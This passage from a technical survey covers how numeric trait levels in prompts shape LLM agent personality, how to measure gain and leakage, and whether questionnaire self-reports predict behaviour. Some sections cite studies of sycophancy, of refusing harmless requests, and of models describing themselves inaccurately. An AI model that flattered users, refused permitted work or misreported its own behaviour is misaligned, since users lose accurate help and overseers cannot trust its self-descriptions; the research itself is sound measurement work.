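With such a table, a developer could set the parts separately, for instance with a high threshold level and a low effort level for an agent that questions everything but gives up quickly. SAC uses a single number instead. Its prompt names the five parts, defines the trait, lists adjectives for levels 1 to 5 and states the chosen level. For warmth, the adjectives run from "mildly warm" at level 1 through "friendly" at 3 to "extremely warm" at 5. The parts then shape the test questions, such as how often the model cheers people up.

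Chittem and colleagues set each of the 16 traits to level 1, 3 or 5 and asked about all 16 traits each time, which came to 11,520 questions per model. On GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the target trait's score generally fell below its unprompted value at level 1, stayed near it at level 3 and rose above it at level 5. They did not test levels 2 and 4, so their results don't show whether models follow the finer steps of the scale.

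A model could also pass the test simply by repeating the number in its prompt. The prompt gave the model a warmth level of 5 and then had it rate its warmth-related behaviour on a scale from 1 to 5. The portrait prompts contained no level to repeat, so SAC's better results may be due more to the form of the question than to the adjectives or the five parts.

### Letting a model search for the text

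All of these formats rely on a person's guess about which words will work. *Profile-LLM* (Dai, Shie and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of words. One language model writes prompts and a second is tested with them, though both can be copies of the same model. In each round, the first model receives the best prompts so far, with their scores, and writes eight new ones. The software scores each new prompt by the second model's answers to questions about everyday situations, where two of the four possible answers fit the trait. An answer counts only if the model also chooses a fitting one when the question is reworded. After 15 to 25 rounds, the software keeps the best of 120 to 200 prompts.

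With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the search helped most with neuroticism. The model chose consistent, fitting answers 16% of the time without a prompt, 43% with a fixed description of the trait, 25% with a P2 portrait and 87% with the prompt the search found. For conscientiousness, all three kinds of prompt scored about 92%. The search mattered less for larger models. On Gemma 3 27B, the fixed description scored between 85% and 95% on all five traits, and for extraversion and agreeableness it scored higher than both the prompt found with Llama and one found with Gemma.

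Dai and colleagues suggest that stopping the search early could set a trait's strength. Average scores for openness, extraversion and neuroticism rose fairly steadily, so a prompt from an early round might serve as a low level and one from a late round as a high level. Agreeableness and conscientiousness levelled off too soon for this. The content of the prompts also changes during the search. For openness, a sampled early prompt describes a hidden community garden, a later one describes a street art festival, and one from near the end describes a mural project in an Indian village. A developer who moved an agent from level 2 to level 4 this way would also change its life story, and any change in its behaviour could come from the story.

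### Fifteen sentences or 125 texts

An agent usually has several traits, so the developer must also decide whether to describe them separately or together. With three traits at five levels each, separate descriptions require 3 × 5 = 15 sentences, from which the software picks one per trait. A joint description of each complete profile can account for how the traits interact, but requires 5³ = 125 texts. In general, k traits with L levels each require k × L separate sentences or Lᵏ joint texts.

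| Traits and levels | Separate sentences | Joint texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight's 3 traits, 5 levels | 15 | 125 |
| Big Five, 9 levels | 45 | 59,049 |
| 16 traits, 5 levels | 80 | About 153 billion |

Separate texts are therefore the usual choice. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026), for example, describes a system that selects a prompt for each personality dimension and combines these prompts with the agent's role description. The one sentence printed in *Hindsight is 20/20* could also have been assembled from a set of 15 stored phrases, since each of its three parts describes one trait.

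Sentences that make sense alone can contradict each other. Suppose a system prompt combines the level 5 text for scepticism above with this text for high empathy: "Accept what people tell you about their situation and respond warmly." A customer writes that an employee promised her a refund because her father was ill. The scepticism text requires the agent to confirm the promise, but the empathy text requires it to accept her account. A single text for both traits could resolve the conflict: "Confirm any fact that the decision depends on, but do it kindly, and do not question how someone feels."

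A developer can catch such conflicts by checking the sentences in pairs, without writing all 125 texts. Three traits make three pairs, each with 5 × 5 combinations of levels, so there are 75 pairs of sentences to check. Most will be harmless, and the developer can add an extra sentence for the few that clash. This check would miss a conflict that arises only when all three sentences are present.

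Separate texts can also weaken each other even when they don't contradict each other. Serapio-García and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every prompt set all five traits to "extremely" high or low. For GPT-4o, the average distance between a trait's low and high scores was about 3.5 points when the prompt set one trait alone and 2.5 when it set all five. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, the distance fell from about 2.5 to 1.0. A developer who tests each sentence alone will probably overestimate its effect in a full profile.

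### When one phrase describes two traits

Some conflicts come from vocabulary. Hindsight, for example, uses "at face value" for both low scepticism and high literalism. More specific wording would avoid this. High literalism could be written as "follow the exact wording of instructions and documents", and high scepticism as "check whether factual claims are true".

The Big Five adjectives cause a bigger problem for anyone who wants only scepticism. In the list that Serapio-García and colleagues use, the adjectives for low agreeableness include "distrustful", but also "unsympathetic", "dishonest", "selfish" and "unkind". A developer who lowers agreeableness to get a careful fact-checker would therefore also be asking for an unsympathetic and dishonest one. Other qualities of a good sceptic belong to different traits. "Analytical" marks high openness in the same list, and *LMLPA* places "cautious"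 under high conscientiousness. Low openness is even worse, because its adjectives include "unintelligent" and "socially conservative". When Flan-PaLM 540B wrote posts with openness at its lowest level, some expressed conservative political views.

Models also associate words for different traits. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) compared the probabilities that language models assign to 100 trait adjectives. Adjectives for the same Big Five trait were strongly correlated, but some adjectives for different traits, such as "introverted" and "introspective", were moderately correlated. Either a single adjective reflects several traits, or the traits are not independent.

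This makes leakage, where changing one trait's setting changes another trait's behaviour, more likely. In the SAC experiment, raising warmth lowered distrust and reserve, and raising distrust increased anxiety and reserve. Chittem and colleagues take such patterns as evidence that the models have absorbed a coherent picture of human personality. But they also told the models in the prompt that adjusting one trait "may affect other traits differently", which partly encouraged the changes.

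A developer can reduce the overlap by stating what each trait applies to. "Be doubtful" could apply to a source, a person's motives or the agent's own abilities. "Be doubtful of factual claims that lack a source" applies only to those claims, so the agent can still be warm to the person making them.

### What a 3 should say

Hindsight sets every trait to 3 by default, so the wording of the midpoint may affect more agents than any other level. The obvious choices ask for different things:

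- Leaving the trait out keeps whatever behaviour the model already has.
- "Neither trusting nor doubtful" asks it to avoid both ends, but doesn't describe what to do instead.
- "Moderately sceptical" asks for some scepticism.
- "Balanced" asks for a compromise, and could lead an agent to present two sides even when the evidence all points one way.

Asking for a "balanced" level of a trait can change a model whose usual behaviour is not balanced, so it differs from leaving the trait unspecified. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* found that models are high in agreeableness without any prompt. For such a model, "neither warm nor cold" is a request to become colder. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) treats an unspecified personality as a separate condition and uses it as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, naming a trait clearly raised openness and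 neuroticism in the models' dialogue but had less effect on conscientiousness and agreeableness.

A model's measured default depends heavily on the test, which complicates writing the 3 to match it. Chittem and colleagues measured the same three models in two ways, without trait prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.5 out of 5 for distrust when it judged how accurately statements described it, and 3.8 when it answered questions about frequency, effort and so on. A midpoint instruction should therefore make the model more distrustful by the first measure and slightly less distrustful by the second.

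The right wording for the midpoint also depends on what level 1 means. In the nine-level scheme of Serapio-García and colleagues, the lowest level is the opposite of the trait, so the middle is neutral. In SAC, level 1 for warmth is still mildly warm, and level 3 is "friendly, attentive, genuinely supportive". A midpoint of 3 would therefore produce a neutral agent if level 1 were the opposite of warmth, but a friendly one if level 1 were mild warmth. Hindsight's scale for scepticism runs from trusting to sceptical, which suggests a neutral middle.

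Hindsight's documentation treats the midpoint inconsistently. It summarizes its research assistant preset as "Questions claims, balanced interpretation". The preset sets both literalism and empathy to 3, but the summary mentions only literalism, as "balanced interpretation".

For a trait like scepticism, the safest midpoint text is probably a description of ordinary good practice, such as checking the claims that a conclusion depends on. A developer who wants the model's usual behaviour should leave the trait out of the prompt, so the software needs a "not set" option separate from level 3, which inserts the midpoint text. Tests also need a run without any trait text. Otherwise, if an agent at 5 checks more sources than an agent at 3, the tester can't rule out that the "balanced" text at 3 reduced the checking.

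## Whether the model's behaviour follows the size of the number

A developer who has written a text for each level still needs to measure the agent's behaviour at every setting to find out whether the levels work, for instance as the share of claims the agent checks against a second source. An agent at scepticism 5 might check more claims than an agent at 4, just as many, or fewer.

### Four tests of a graded setting

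The results can pass or fail four tests:

- Monotonicity: each higher setting produces at least as much of the behaviour as the one below it.
- Distinct levels: a tester can tell the behaviour at one setting from the behaviour at the next.
- Gain: the slope of achieved against requested trait strength. At 1 the behaviour moves as far as asked, and at 0 it does not move.
- Leakage: changing one trait's setting changes another trait's behaviour. Ideally there is none.

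To calculate the gain, the tester puts both the settings and the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, so that settings 1 to 5 become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Let xᵢ be the requested strength at setting i, yᵢ the average behaviour there, and x̄ and ȳ the means of each. The gain is the slope of the least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest total squared error:

gain = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

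Suppose an agent checks claims at rates of 0.20, 0.22, 0.23, 0.35 and 0.38 as scepticism goes from 1 to 5. The gain is 0.1225 / 0.625, or about 0.20. The rank correlation, which compares only the order, is 1 because the rate rises at every step, and the ordinary correlation is 0.94. Someone who saw only the correlations would think this control worked very well, although going from the lowest setting to the highest adds just 18 percentage points.

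These five settings also produce only about two distinct levels. With 200 claims per setting, chance could easily explain the gaps between 20%, 22% and 23%, or between 35% and 38%, but probably not the jump from 23% to 35%. Reliably telling 20% from 22% would take thousands of claims per setting.

The gain of 0.20 is based on the assumption that the agent should check no claims at scepticism 1 and all claims at 5. If the developer only wants a range from 20% to 40%, the same results cover nearly all of it, and the gain is 0.98. A gain figure therefore means little unless the tester states what the lowest and highest settings should produce. This is easy enough for checking claims, but empathy has no agreed maximum.

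The same formula measures leakage if y is the behaviour for a different trait from the one being varied. Hindsight's three traits give nine slopes. The three gains should be near 1, and the six leakages should be near 0. Leakage can also affect behaviour that has no setting, as when raising only empathy changes factual accuracy.

### Style levels written as numbers

The closest published test of a line like "skepticism=4" concerns writing style. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, settings such as "formality: 2/7" before 100 writing requests. GPT-5-mini then acted as a judge model (a language model that rates other models' answers) and scored how strongly each style came through, also from 1 to 7. The average slope was 0.32, so raising a setting from 1 to 7 raised the score by about two points, rather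 than the six it would have risen if scores had matched the settings. This was even though these prompts, unlike Hindsight's trait line, stated the top of the scale.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that compares the log-probability of each possible next token with and without a phrase such as "in a formal tone", then multiplies the difference by a chosen factor. This raised the average slope to 0.61 on the same model, so the low gain was not simply a limit on what the model could write. Both slopes depend on a judge that agreed only moderately with human raters.

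Models are better at getting the order of levels right. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) prompted three medium-sized models for levels 0 to 4 of six qualities and had GPT-4.1 compare the resulting texts in pairs. For formality in written arguments, the average rank correlation between requested and judged level was 0.92 on Llama 3.2 11B, 0.98 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.99 on Qwen3 14B. Clarity was much harder to control, with correlations of −0.02, 0.52 and 0.65. This may be because these models write clearly by default and tend to keep doing so when asked to be unclear.

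Pairwise comparisons show which text is more formal but not by how much, so they cannot measure gain. The high questionnaire correlations that Cho and Cheong report cannot measure it either. How much the behaviour changes can differ greatly between models, as it did between GPT-4o and Mistral 7B Instruct in the adjective test by Serapio-García and colleagues.

### Ten degree words and five outputs

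Prompts that use degree words rely on the model treating "slightly" as less than "considerably". *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The model managed how working time in a fictional job was divided among three tasks. A typical request was "Architects should spend [WORD] more time on innovation", and the model called a tool to set a new share for that task.

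Tabach used ten words, ranked from weak to strong in six tiers: slightly and marginally; somewhat and mildly; moderately; considerably and substantially; significantly; drastically and dramatically. He ran every request 30 times at each of two temperature settings, which control how random the model's choices are. Including a few control runs, the total was 6,620.

When the request did not include the current share, the ten words produced only five different median outputs at temperature 0. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced a share of 0.50. "Moderately" produced 0.45, less than "slightly", and Tabach suggests the model may have treated it as a call for restraint. The five stronger words produced 0.60, 0.65 or 0.70. The rank correlation between a word's tier and the output was still 0.845, and raising the temperature to 0.7 changed little. However, Tabach did not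 test a request without a degree word, so 0.50 may be this model's usual answer to any request for more.

In a second condition, the request also gave the current share, which ranged from 0% to 89%. This starting share now mattered far more than the word. Grouping the runs by starting share explained 78% of the variation in the ranked outputs, while grouping them by word explained 8%. These percentages come from separate tests, so they shouldn't be added together. The word mattered more when there was more room for an increase. For starting shares up to 25%, the word explained 65% of the variation and the starting share 13%. Between 32% and 75%, the word explained 6.5% and the starting share 88%. At a starting share of 75%, all ten words gave a median of 80%.

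At 89%, similar words could lead to different actions. The five weakest words always produced a small increase. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" each produced no change in 30 runs, and "dramatically" produced a change only once. The usual explanation in the model's responses was that the shares had to add up to 100%. But "drastically" produced a change in 28 of 30 runs, with a median of 91%.

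Some of this is sensible, because a share that is already at 89% cannot rise much. Tabach also ranked the words himself and had no comparison with people, who might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as equal.

The experiment is only a loose guide to personality text. Its degree words modify one action, and the model responds with one number. In a trait prompt, the degree word modifies a description of the model and should affect many answers. Tabach did not test "a bit", "very" or "extremely", which Serapio-García and colleagues use in their adjective scale. Still, his result for "moderately" is a reason to test a midpoint text such as "moderately sceptical" before making it the default.

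The effect of the starting state probably has a parallel for traits. At both scepticism 2 and scepticism 5, an agent should approve a launch if every item on the checklist is complete and confirmed, and refuse if nothing is done. A tester who uses only such clear cases will see no effect of the setting on the conclusion, so the test also needs cases with mixed evidence.

In Tabach's control runs, which specified exact shares, the model produced exactly those shares. It could follow a number that referred to a definite quantity, as the "two" in "check two sources" does. The 4 in "skepticism=4" does not count anything.

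### Emotional intensity

A model's emotional tone can closely follow the order of the requested values while changing very little. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, describe emotion with two numbers from −1 to 1: valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B to hit targets on both. For each prompt and target, they sampled several answers, measured their emotion with a separate model, and trained Llama to prefer the answers closer to the target.

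They then varied the requested valence (how pleasant the tone is) and arousal from −1 to 1. The correlation between requested and achieved valence was 0.94, but achieved valence rose by an average of only 0.26 for each 1-point increase in the request, and arousal by only 0.13. When the requested valence was 1, the most pleasant tone possible, the answers reached only about 0.19.

Kim and Khalid trace this undershoot to the sampled answers. DPO can only teach a model to prefer an answer that is in the sample, and the original model rarely wrote very emotional answers. The most extreme answer in each sample averaged only 0.22 from neutral in valence and 0.13 in arousal. The training targets were also mostly mild, because they came from a corpus of largely neutral text. Replacing the written target with a learned numerical input did not help, so the format of the request was probably not the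 cause.

To fix this, they spread the training targets evenly over the whole range and sampled 16 answers at a higher temperature to get more extreme ones. This raised the valence gain to 0.40 on Llama and 0.44 on Qwen3-8B, still less than half of what the targets specified. Arousal on Llama stayed at about 0.14 and varied a lot between training runs.

These figures are for models trained to follow emotion targets, so a developer who only prompts a model, for example with "respond very excitedly", should not expect a gain of 0.26. The sampled answers are more relevant to prompting because they came from the model before this training. They suggest that prompting alone would also undershoot, but Kim and Khalid do not report a gain for it. Their measuring model was trained on the same largely neutral corpus and may rate very excited text as milder than it is. Kim and Khalid had no human readers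 to check this.

### School grades as a setting for ability

A number in a prompt can also specify ability. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) told 11 models to act as an average student in grade 4, 8 or 12 (roughly 9, 13 and 17 years old). The models answered 489 multiple-choice questions from a US national assessment. The researchers used real students' results on the same questions to calculate each model's percentile for that grade. A perfect imitation of the average student would score 50.

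| Model | Grade 4 reading, no grade in prompt | Grade 4 reading, grade in prompt | Grade 8 maths, no grade in prompt | Grade 8 maths, grade in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.7 | 61.8 | 70.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2 | 5.2 | 99.3 | 22.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.3 | 67.9 | 43.5 | 49.0 |

The same kind of instruction barely affected o3-mini and pushed Qwen2.5-7B far below the average student. GPT-3.5 Turbo came fairly close to the target in grade 4 reading but missed it badly in grade 8 maths. No combination of model and prompt matched the average student in both subjects at every grade. The most detailed prompt told the model to consider whether such a student would get the question right and, if not, to give the most likely wrong answer. It changed scores the most but did not always bring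 them closest to the target of 50.

These prompts changed which answers the models chose, so a number in a prompt can affect conclusions as well as tone. But the results don't show whether ability rises with the grade number. Srivatsa and colleagues list violations of the expected order, but each grade's percentile compares a model with different students on different questions, so a perfect imitator would score 50 at every grade.

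### Changes that the setting did not ask for

A tester can detect leakage only by measuring traits whose settings stay fixed, as Chittem and colleagues did when they changed one trait and asked about all 16. Text rewriting allows a more exact test because software can measure the text with fixed formulas. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to change a text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length. Their prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones.

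They treat each request as an arrow from the original text to the target. Miscalibration is the error along the arrow, from changing the text too much or too little. Orthogonality is the sideways movement as a proportion of the total distance moved. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of the models they tested, at 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved about as far sideways as in the requested direction. Not all of this is leakage, because most requests named three qualities, and changing those in the wrong proportions also counts as sideways movement.

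Leakage is clearer in a simpler comparison by Chang and colleagues. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read, without mentioning formality, it tended to make the text more formal too. It also did worse on requests that went against this tendency, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. A request for a sceptical but warm agent could have the same problem if the model associates doubt with coldness.

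Better prompts reduced miscalibration on Llama 3.1 8B, but side effects remained severe under every prompt tested. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 after specific instructions were added and the instruction to leave everything else unchanged was removed. Larger models were better calibrated but had nearly as many side effects.

Setting more than one trait can also weaken the response to each, as Serapio-García and colleagues found with questionnaires. Labroo and colleagues tested this with stories. For Llama 3.2 11B, the rank correlation for humour fell from 0.81 to 0.36 when the prompt also set a level of persuasiveness, while for Qwen3 14B it fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. A developer should therefore test each trait with the others set to several levels.

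### How the judge's rating scale changes the result

When a judge model measures the behaviour, the rating scale it uses affects the result. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models from 2026, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. They kept the texts the same and changed one feature of the scale at a time: the number of points, whether it allowed decimals, or whether it included negative numbers. With scores converted to a range from 0 to 1, one such change shifted a text's score by about 0.10 on average and moved about 20% of texts between the low, middle and high thirds of the scale. Giving the judge a detailed rubric did not help.

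Toxicity was the most sensitive, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category. It runs from none to a lot, unlike sentiment, which runs between two opposites. On scales with negative numbers, the judges appeared to treat 0 as "not toxic" although it was the midpoint. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend scales without negative numbers for qualities that run from none to a lot, such as the amount of supportive language in an answer. A scale from trusting to sceptical has two opposite ends, as sentiment does.

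The gain depends only on differences between scores, so it stays the same if a judge's scale raises every score equally but falls if the scale squeezes the scores together. Suppose a judge gives average scores of 0.20 at the lowest setting and 0.38 at the highest, and that on another scale the same answers get 0.25 and 0.33. Each score moves by only 0.05, but the difference drops from 0.18 to 0.08. Averages over many texts may shift less than the single texts that Jo and colleagues measured, but even a small shift is enough to change a low gain a lot.

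Models also agree with human raters more closely on some scales than on others. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if a judge rates everything a point too high. Agreement between the average human and average model scores was 0.853 on a scale of 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. For open-ended chat answers, however, agreement was highest on 0–10.

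The models' own scores were also less consistent across scales for open-ended answers (0.74) than for toxicity (0.95). This seems to conflict with the findings of Jo and colleagues, but all three of these scales start at 0, so they can't show the effect of negative numbers. Rating an agent's personality is probably more like rating open-ended answers. A tester should keep the judge's scale the same across all settings and repeat the analysis with a second scale. For behaviour such as checking sources, the tester can avoid the problem by counting the actions in the agent's log.

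### Choosing the numbers after measuring

A developer can also measure the behaviour first and assign the numbers afterwards. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, did this with activation steering, training a controller that changes a model's internal activations. They measured the average trait score on a set of questions at several steering strengths, then fitted a rising curve and used it to find the strength needed for each target score.

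For sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) on Qwen3-8B, targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 produced scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on new questions, so the score rose about 1.1 points for each point added to the target. Across seven traits and three small models, scores missed their targets by an average of 4.7 to 6.2 points. But the controller could reach only 14 to 22 of the 28 targets, depending on the model. Different traits also needed different steering strengths to reach the same score.

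Steering requires access to the model's internal values, but a developer could calibrate prompts in a similar way. They could write a dozen versions of the scepticism text, measure how many claims the agent checks with each, and choose five whose rates are evenly spaced. In the worked example, no setting gives a rate between 23% and 35% or above 38%, so a developer who wants the agent to check 60% of claims would need a stronger text. Jin and colleagues measure the curve again whenever they retrain the controller, and a developer would similarly need to remeasure the prompts after switching models.

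## Questionnaire answers compared with behaviour

Counting how many claims an agent checks requires a working agent, suitable tasks and many runs. A personality questionnaire is much quicker to run, so many studies of trait prompts, including Cho and Cheong's study of Big5-Scaler, rely on the model's self-reports.

A questionnaire is a stricter test of personality than the model's wording. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) notes that simple software can identify a single trait from superficial word cues with 60–80% accuracy, whereas a questionnaire requires consistent answers across many items. But a model can meet that requirement by recognising which trait each item is about and answering in line with its prompt.

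### Shared vocabulary

The prompt and the questionnaire often use the same words. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, cooperative, empathetic", then had them fill in the Big Five Inventory, which has an item about liking to cooperate with others. A model that merely connects "cooperative" with "cooperate" will score high on agreeableness, so a high score doesn't show whether a model would also give way in an argument. Similarly, a model told that it is "very doubtful" will probably agree that it questions what people tell it, even if it never checks a second source.

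Models do seem to rely on such cues. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) describes testing models with a questionnaire about personal values. When the researchers made it less obvious which value an item measured, the models answered items about the same value less consistently. The researchers also gave models demographic personas, which changed the questionnaire answers in the direction expected for each group but changed the probabilities of the models' other text in no coherent direction.

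Early studies found more basic problems. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), ChatGPT and several Llama models got clearly different scores when the same questionnaire was given with each of three equivalent instructions. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) adds that models lean towards socially desirable answers when they infer that they are taking a personality test.

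Newer models answer questionnaires more consistently. In a 2026 study of 11 models with persona prompts, answers to the items for each Big Five trait were about as consistent with one another as people's answers are. That removes one objection to questionnaires, but a model's answers can be consistent and still not match its behaviour.

### The Personality Illusion

Han and colleagues compared self-reports with behaviour directly. They used 12 instruction-tuned models, six of them small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and six large: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which is control over one's impulses and progress towards goals. It also did versions of tasks that psychologists use with people:

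- Risk-taking: the model chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, but a bad card loses points and ends the game.
- Stereotyping: the model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups.
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice. One measure compares its confidence with its accuracy, and the other compares the two ratings.
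- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma with yes or no, then answers again after the user argues for the opposite choice. The measure is how often it switches.

The dilemmas have no objectively correct answer, so the last task measures conformity and not a loss of accuracy.

Most pairs of trait and task had an expected direction, based on research on people. For instance, extraverts tend to take more risks, and agreeable people tend to conform more. In the models, only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction, when chance would give 50%. The larger models did somewhat better. Counting all links, significant or not, 64% went in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3 235B's result was reliably above chance.

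These comparisons used the models' default personalities. In an experiment more relevant to developers, Han and colleagues added a persona prompt for agreeableness or self-regulation, using three formats from earlier studies. They then tested whether a statistical model could detect the persona from the questionnaire scores, or from the behaviour.

In the highlighted result for agreeableness, a logistic regression gave the questionnaire score a coefficient of 3.95, so a self-reported agreeableness one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (e^3.95). The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03 and is indistinguishable from no effect. Across the three formats, the sycophancy coefficients ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and the largest was statistically significant, so the persona may have had a small effect on sycophancy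 in one format. The self-regulation persona also clearly changed the self-reports, but risk-taking did not predict its presence in any format.

The self-regulation persona also shows the problem of shared vocabulary. Its prompts used words such as "disciplined", "organized" and "focused", which typically describe a conscientious person. Self-reported conscientiousness was a stronger indicator of the persona (coefficients of 4.2 to 4.8) than self-reported self-regulation was (2.2 to 2.9).

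The experiment is a limited test of trait prompts in general. It covered two traits with one task each, and it is not clear that a disciplined player should turn over fewer cards when told to maximise points. The models had to reply with a single number or word, so the tasks measured their conclusions and gave them no chance to change their procedure, for example by checking more evidence. Han and colleagues also did not test reasoning models.

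*ActTraitBench* (2026) reports a similar gap on a different set of tasks. With persona prompts, 12 of 14 models matched the target personality less closely in their behaviour than in their self-reports. The questionnaires therefore made the personas look more successful than they were, though the prompts may still have changed the models' behaviour.

### Situational judgement tests

The gap may exist because the questionnaires and the tasks measure different things. Liking to cooperate is only loosely related to changing one's mind about a moral dilemma. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reduced this mismatch in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* by basing the behavioural tests on the questionnaire items.

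The researchers started with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They kept the 155 that could become advice and reworded each as advice a chatbot might give, such as trying to see things from another person's side when upset with them. From these they produced 2,262 situational judgement tests, which are short, realistic scenarios with a choice between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked that each scenario matched its statement, and ten others chose the action they preferred.

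The 25 models included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each gave 20 free-text answers per scenario, and a judge model matched every answer to one of the two actions. To compare these choices with the models' self-reports, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people agreed on an action. If one action is plainly better, a model's choice of it is weak evidence of its disposition. The cutoff excluded the Iceland case, where everyone surveyed preferred to wait but Grok 4 advised booking.

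All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is hard to interpret because the share of impulsive recommendations also depends on how tempting the scenarios made the impulsive action. Comparing the models with each other gives better evidence, since they all faced the same scenarios. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. Even within a single model, agreeing more strongly with a statement did not reliably mean giving advice that matched it.

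The instructions limited answers to two sentences and required a definite recommendation. Without these instructions, most models tended to say that both options were possible. The results therefore describe what models advise when a user insists on a choice, and an agent that is freer to ask questions might behave differently.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Another possible explanation is that the Big Five and similar scales describe people, and that models differ in other ways. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this with 300 new items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Their answers fell into five groups, and Contreras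 kept 100 items that measured these reliably.

He then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests. Three judge models rated nearly all of them, though none rated responses from its own developer's models. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Judge models and human ratings |
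|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, gives structured answers | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

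The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings limits these correlations to a maximum of between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait, so noise alone doesn't explain the low average. Guardedness is the clearest failure because people and judge models agreed most closely about it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The evidence for single traits is weaker because there were only 25 models and the intervals are wide. Even the correlation of 0.40 for verbosity could be due to chance, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

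Questionnaire answers can appear to match behaviour more closely when judge models rate the behaviour than when people do. For responsiveness, self-report correlated 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely significant in a single test, so it may not replicate. Still, a developer who checks a questionnaire only against a judge model could conclude that it works when people would disagree.

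The studies by Contreras and by Taubenfeld and colleagues compare models without trait prompts. They show that a questionnaire is a poor way to find out which model is more cautious. They don't test whether raising a setting makes a particular model more cautious. Han and colleagues' persona experiment comes closer to testing that.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

The most detailed reply is *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), by the same seven researchers as *The Personality Illusion* and one new co-author. It raises two objections to earlier work, including their own. First, Big Five traits predict specific behaviour poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so a weak link in models is not surprising. Second, earlier studies gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so the model did the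 task without its questionnaire answers in context.

They therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. This psychological theory predicts a specific action from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and, above all, their intention. In people, intention correlates with behaviour at about 0.47. A Big Five item might concern general caution, while the new items concerned turning over cards carefully in this game. Each questionnaire described one of two policies for the task, such as judging independently or deferring when uncertain, without telling the model to follow it.

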